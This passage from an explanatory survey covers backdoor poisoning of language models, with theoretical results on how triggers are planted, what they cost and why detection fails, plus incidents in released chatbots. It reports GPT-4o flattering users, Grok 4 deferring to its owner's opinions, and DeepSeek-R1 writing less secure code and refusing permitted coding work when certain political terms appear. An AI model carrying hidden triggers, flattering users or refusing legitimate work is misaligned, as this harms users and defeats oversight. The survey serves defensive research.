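These attackers build part of the model or control its random numbers, but someone who posts poisoned text on the web can do neither. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot plant a trigger condition that is easy to install but infeasible for others to learn from examples.

Let V(x) equal 1 if input x meets the trigger condition and 0 if it doesn't. The condition could be a phrase, a writing style or a rule that uses a secret number. The argument then goes as follows:

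1. The attacker prepares a set S of inputs labeled with V(x). In practice the label is the answer attached to each input, which is either the payload or a normal answer.
2. The developer trains a model on S. Nothing else in the training depends on V.
3. If the attack succeeds, the model usually produces the payload when V(x) = 1 and rarely does when V(x) = 0. Running the model and watching for the payload is therefore a way to calculate V, with few errors.
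4. Steps 2 and 3 together turn labeled examples into a working copy of V, which is what it means to learn V.
5. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same steps and get an equally accurate copy.

The learned copy is h(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B equals 1 if the payload appears. If V is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning therefore cannot install it, so an attacker limited to poisoning cannot teach a model to check digital signatures. The argument applies only if the attacker draws the training inputs from the same distribution on which the backdoor is later tested. It does not cover inputs optimized to carry the secret in some other way.

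Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models separated triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 percent. Under a hard rule, the attackers multiplied each number by a secret number, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Both sides' models scored about 50 percent on new lists, the same as guessing, although the attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples.

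The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. It does not show how to find the first example or how to detect that a model has a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of five random tokens, for instance, a few labeled examples would reveal it because they would all contain that sequence, but a tester would essentially never type it by chance.

Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red-teaming or from investigating an attack after it happens. In one experiment, the defender obtained examples with an existing trigger inversion tool, but the search targeted the payload's exact words, which someone testing a model before release would not usually know.

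### What a trigger costs in clean behavior

A poisoned model might still make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which testers could notice. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, calculate limits on this cost. In their main setting, the attacker poisons a share ρ of the training examples by shifting each input in the same direction by the same amount and changing its label. The poisoned model's error on clean inputs is then at least:

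C₁(ρg)^β − C₂e

Here g measures how common clean data are in the region that the trigger moves inputs to, and C₁, C₂ and β are positive constants. The term e comes from the error that any model makes when data are limited. For many training methods, e vanishes as the amount of data grows, leaving an error that depends on ρ and g. A trigger that resembles ordinary inputs therefore causes the model to make errors on some of those inputs, while an unusual trigger causes fewer such errors.

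Wang and colleagues observed this in a classifier of handwritten digits with a square patch as the trigger. Accuracy on clean images was 89 percent when the patch had a brightness of 3 out of 255, and 99 percent when the brightness was 30. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also finds that clean accuracy rises as the trigger used in training gets stronger, but that attack success peaks and then falls. The proof covers models similar to linear ones, though an image network showed the same pattern.

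If the clean data never vary in some direction, however, a trigger in that direction can be as small as the attacker likes and still succeed, with no lasting loss of accuracy on clean data. Wang and colleagues prove this for both classifiers and generative models. The result fits the hypothesis in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) that a good attack should barely change the model's predictions.

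Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. For example, a linear model might score inputs by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is zero in all the clean data. Training on that data with a penalty on large weights sets w₂ to zero. Adding one poisoned example with a large x₂ makes w₂ nonzero, and the attacker can then change the model's answer by raising x₂. On clean inputs w₂x₂ is still zero, so the poisoned model gives exactly the same answers as the clean one.

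A tester could run this model on every clean input without finding a trace, but someone who read its weights might wonder why w₂ was not zero. Proving that clean behavior is unchanged therefore does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly do not address detection. The poisoned example may also stand out in the training data, since the size that guarantees success in their theorem can grow with the dataset. Much smaller examples worked in their experiments, however.

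### How rarity affects detection

A rare trigger is harder for a tester to meet by chance. But once someone uses it, its rarity can make it easier to recognize, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, show with a game. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to decide which it is. With unlimited computing, the best guaranteed chance of success is:

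max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It equals the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Θ means the formula is correct up to a constant factor.

The defender collects samples of the suspect function's answers, uses each sample to predict the answer for the given input, and takes a majority vote. If the altered answers are rare, most samples contain none, so the vote gives the original function's answer. A disagreement between the vote and the suspect function exposes the trigger. If the altered answers were common, the predictions would reproduce them and the vote would agree with the suspect function.

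The constants in the proof give a chance of error of at most about 15 × VC × ε, where VC is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers altered. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one answer in a million altered, that limit is 1.5 percent. A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the billions. At one billion, the proof guarantees 95 percent success only if fewer than about one answer in 300 billion is altered, and the calculation could take impossibly long.

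Christiano and colleagues find fast defenses for simpler functions. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense works for general computer programs, because an attacker can scramble the program so that the defender cannot spot the altered answer.

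The game suits monitoring after release better than testing before it, because the defender is given an input that may contain the trigger. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study the tester's problem, which is to judge whether someone poisoned a model without seeing a triggered input. They suppose that the attacker replaces a share γ of N training examples. Even a detector that sees the training data and knows exactly how clean and poisoned examples are distributed is wrong with a probability of at least:

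½ − (γN / 2) × TV

Here γN is the expected number of poisoned examples, and TV is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples, which is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. With 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues needed, the detector would be wrong at least 37.5 percent of the time if the distance were 0.001. But the gibberish in those documents would put the distance much closer to 1, where the formula sets no limit on detection. An attacker gets this protection only by using very few poisoned examples or poison that closely resembles clean data.

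Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector works against every possible attacker unless the data are extremely simple. To guarantee an error rate of 10 percent, a detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for images of handwritten digits, but only about 10 for a small table of flower measurements. These figures describe the worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector and designs the poison to defeat it. Detection can still work with assumptions about the attacker. For example, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data and derives a detection method with guarantees.

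### Which attackers the proofs cover

| What the attacker controls | Who might have this control | What the proofs establish | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Someone who posts text online | The attacker cannot install a condition that is infeasible to learn (Kaneko) | Any model, if the trigger enters only through labels |
| Some of the training data | Someone who posts text online | Clean answers can stay exactly the same (Peinemann and colleagues) | Linear models with an unused direction in the data |
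| Some of the training data | Someone who posts text online | No detector works against every attacker (Pichler and colleagues) | Any model, in the worst case |
| The random numbers in training | A training company or an insider | A backdoor can be undetectable even from the weights (Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues) | Certain networks with random features |
| The finished model | A training company or someone who uploads models | Nobody without the key can find an input where the answers differ (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier, with a visible signature check |

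None of these results settles whether poisoned web text must leave a trace in a large language model. The proofs of white-box undetectability do not apply, because the attacker controls neither the weights nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, but they infer this from the success of existing defenses rather than from a proof. Kaneko's theorem rules out certain trigger conditions, but not an ordinary secret phrase.

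Someone who uploads a finished model has more options, but ordinary language models don't meet the conditions of the strongest proofs. For instance, their first layer is normally trained rather than left random. Bogdanov and colleagues describe 2024 research that extends white-box undetectability to language models by scrambling programs inside them, but the method is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain scrambled programs. Kaneko cites another construction, by Draguns and colleagues, that writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. For image classifiers, Khilar cites a 2026 proof by Choudhary and colleagues that covers the weights of pretrained networks.

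White-box undetectability, where it holds, also limits tools that recover triggers from weights. As Khilar points out, an inspector can test a recovered trigger, so a tool that reliably recovered triggers would also detect the backdoor.

Developers who train their own models can guard against tampering with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate the numbers jointly, so that the result is random as long as at least one server is honest. When a customer hires a company to do the training, Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the company prove it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers the customer supplied. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help if the customer also relies on the company to choose the procedure.

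## Oddities noticed in released models

Proofs can rule out certain triggers, but they can't be used to predict what people will notice while using a commercial model. People have noticed many oddities in released models, and some developers have explained how these were found. Nobody has shown that any of the oddities described here came from a planted trigger, but they are useful because most of the people who noticed them were not looking for a backdoor.

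### Claude's worse answers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. The company eventually traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models, not to the weights.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of the report that Sam McAllister wrote for Anthropic, describes a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

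Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The last bug sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token. Whether this happened depended on which other operations ran nearby and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The xz-utils backdoor also behaved differently under a debugger, but by design.

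In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic says its routine evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

A later fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began clearing old reasoning from these sessions on 26 March 2026. The software should have done this once, when the user came back, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices.

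This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trial use by staff. When users complained, engineers at first had trouble telling the reports apart from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause. Another change from the same period, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic withdrew it after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop on one of them.

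### Flattery and goblins

After OpenAI's April 2025 update, GPT-4o flattered users in ordinary conversation, so nobody needed a special prompt to notice. Some expert testers had sensed a problem before the launch, but some were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI's release process also had no evaluation for it. The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the company could see that the behavior was wrong. The training changes it later suspected included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

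After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and other creatures in unrelated answers, a habit that took months to explain. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, and that OpenAI apparently did not find this very concerning at the time. By March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, some users were complaining that goblins appeared in "almost every conversation".

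A second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward used to train this personality had accidentally favored creature metaphors. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

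But a third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality. The habit had spread through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The search also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

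Of these cases, this one is the closest to a trace of an idle trigger, because a behavior tied to one condition became noticeable when the condition was absent. A developer could look for such a habit before release by counting words in the answers of the old and new models. If a word appears in 1 in 10,000 of the old model's answers and is 175 percent more common in the new model's, detecting the rise takes about 96,000 answers from each model, with the same error risks as for benchmark scores. Checking 50,000 different words at once would take roughly four times as many answers, because avoiding thousands of false alarms requires a stricter threshold. Software can generate and count that many answers, but the developer could not tell from the result whether a reward, a change of style or an attacker had caused the rise.

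### Grok 4 and the views of its owner

xAI introduced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users had noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a contested political question. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with first documenting this. In one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

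In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing the behavior on his first attempt by asking the model which side it supported. Grok displayed its reasoning, so he could see it searching for Musk's posts. The behavior was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and gave the opposite answer. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* adds that Grok did not refer to Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

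Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. He guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and used his opinions to guide its own. By 15 July xAI had given a similar explanation and added an instruction that Grok should not rely on Musk's stated beliefs. It is unclear what tests before the launch had shown. According to the Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, xAI had not published a system card, the technical description that usually accompanies a new model.

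### Political terms and insecure code

People found Grok's habit by using the product, but the security company CrowdStrike found the effect of political terms on DeepSeek-R1's code by deliberately searching for it. CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) ten months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model. It gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location, and ran every task five times with each variation.

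DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2 percent of cases when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, and in 19 percent of cases without these details. A programmer who received flawed code for such a customer would have no reason to blame the word "Tibet", since the model wrote flawed code almost one time in five without it. Reliably detecting a rise of this size takes about 410 answers with these details and 410 without them.

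CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each variation. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about six of 120 harmless phrases would appear to have an effect by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern, because the phrases with significant increases included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. An AI judge rated the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

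The model's refusals were much easier to notice. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, so someone who made three such requests would have about an 83 percent chance of at least one refusal. Sometimes the model wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without any outside filter, so the behavior must have come from the weights.

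CrowdStrike did not have enough information to establish the cause, and DeepSeek does not appear to have published an explanation. The researchers think it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code. They suggest that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. This would be a form of emergent misalignment.

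### Frequent faults and conditional ones

| Oddity | Where it appeared | Who noticed | Time until a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Ordinary conversation | Some testers before release, then OpenAI and users | 4 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Users | 30 days |
| Claude's stray characters | Occasional answers from several models | Users | About 8 days |
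| Claude Code's forgetfulness | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Users | 15 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Mainly one personality setting | OpenAI and users | A few months |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Some contested questions | Users | Within 6 days |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | More often with certain political terms | Researchers who were looking for it | No known repair |

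The frequency of misrouting explains part of this. If requests had been independent, a Claude user would have needed about 86 of them for an even chance of reaching a wrong server when 0.8 percent were misrouted, but only about four when 16 percent were. A misrouted request might still have returned a normal-looking answer.

For a conditional oddity, the rate in ordinary use is:

f = c × r

Here c is the share of inputs that meet the condition, and r is the share of those inputs on which the oddity appears. If one programming request in 100,000 mentioned Falun Gong and the model refused 45 percent of those, people would have to make about 150,000 programming requests for an even chance of seeing a refusal. Grok's behavior was also conditional and inconsistent, but contested politics is among the first topics people try on a new chatbot. They could then find most of the explanation in Grok's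 visible reasoning.

An attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary users would almost never encounter, so a tester would have to notice some change in the model's behavior when the trigger was absent. Of the cases here, only the goblin habit clearly appeared outside its original condition, because later training had spread it.

### Errors that nobody planted

A tester looking for odd behavior also has to deal with frequent ordinary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading models fail questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. They started from widely shared social media posts about elementary errors, then wrote new questions of the same sort. They included a question only if a wrong answer from a leading model would seem absurd.

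The final test has 544 questions in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, making 11 to 22 absurd mistakes per run. Each could answer every group's questions at least some of the time, but they averaged 85.8 percent when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and all four versions.

These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because each group began with a question that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. They still give a fair idea of the ordinary errors a tester has to ignore. It is normal for a model to fail one wording of a simple question and pass another, so a sudden change in behavior after a small rewording is weak evidence of a trigger. An absurd error on text is more suspicious than one on a picture, because errors in visual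 perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

### Whether anyone would suspect a backdoor

A misconfigured server caused Claude to produce stray Thai characters, which looked much like the payload in experiments by Souly and colleagues, where a trigger switched a model from English to German. An investigator who saw only the answers could not have told the server fault from a backdoor. Comparing servers would have revealed the difference, because poisoned weights would misbehave on all of them.

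The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes users' speculation that Anthropic was deliberately throttling its service or had quietly changed its models. They suspected the developer, not an outsider who had tampered with the training data.

Grok's searches for Musk's views could also be read as a sign of secret loyalty to him. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues for studying models that secretly serve someone's interests. It cites a released model, apparently Grok 4, that consulted one person's views on some political questions, but it does not call this a planted loyalty. Grok also displayed the searches to users, so they were not well hidden.

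Where developers found a cause, it was always ordinary, so they have good reason to expect an ordinary defect the next time. But they can repair a symptom without finding its cause. xAI changed Grok's instructions within days, and OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing its system prompt. If a planted trigger had caused either oddity, the repair might have removed the only clue and left the trigger in the weights. Freund did something similar when he suppressed the valgrind warning in February 2024. Only in the goblin investigation are developers known to have searched the training examples for an odd word, and the same kind of search might lead a developer to poisoned text.

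### The search for a confirmed case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone finding a maliciously planted trigger by chance in a widely used AI model. The closest case is the text by Pliny the Liberator that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data, but Banerjee and Aarne describe it as the work of a known researcher, not as something a tester found by chance.

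Some reports that seem to confirm hidden triggers in released models describe something else. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that models with hidden triggers have already appeared "in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration that put a model giving false information on a public site. The heise online article *Hugging Face* describes manipulated files on that model-sharing site that gave attackers remote access to a user's computer. The malicious code was in the file format, not in the model's learned behavior.

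halaali198, in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, reported another file of this kind in March 2026. It claimed to be a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, but had no real weights at all. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and the site's scanners had either found nothing or not finished checking it.

Malware scanners are even less likely to find a planted trigger because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, such a trigger does not run malicious code. The public record therefore overrepresents attacks that conventional security tools can recognize, on top of the survivorship bias that affects all known backdoors. A developer who found a phrase that unlocked harmful answers might also assume it was a natural trojan, one that nobody planted, and never look for an attacker.

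The absence of known cases makes it unlikely that widely used models contain many planted triggers of a kind that people easily find, but there could be a few, or a larger number that almost nobody would notice. If attackers had planted 20 triggers, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about one in a million. If each had a 5 percent chance, it would be 36 percent.
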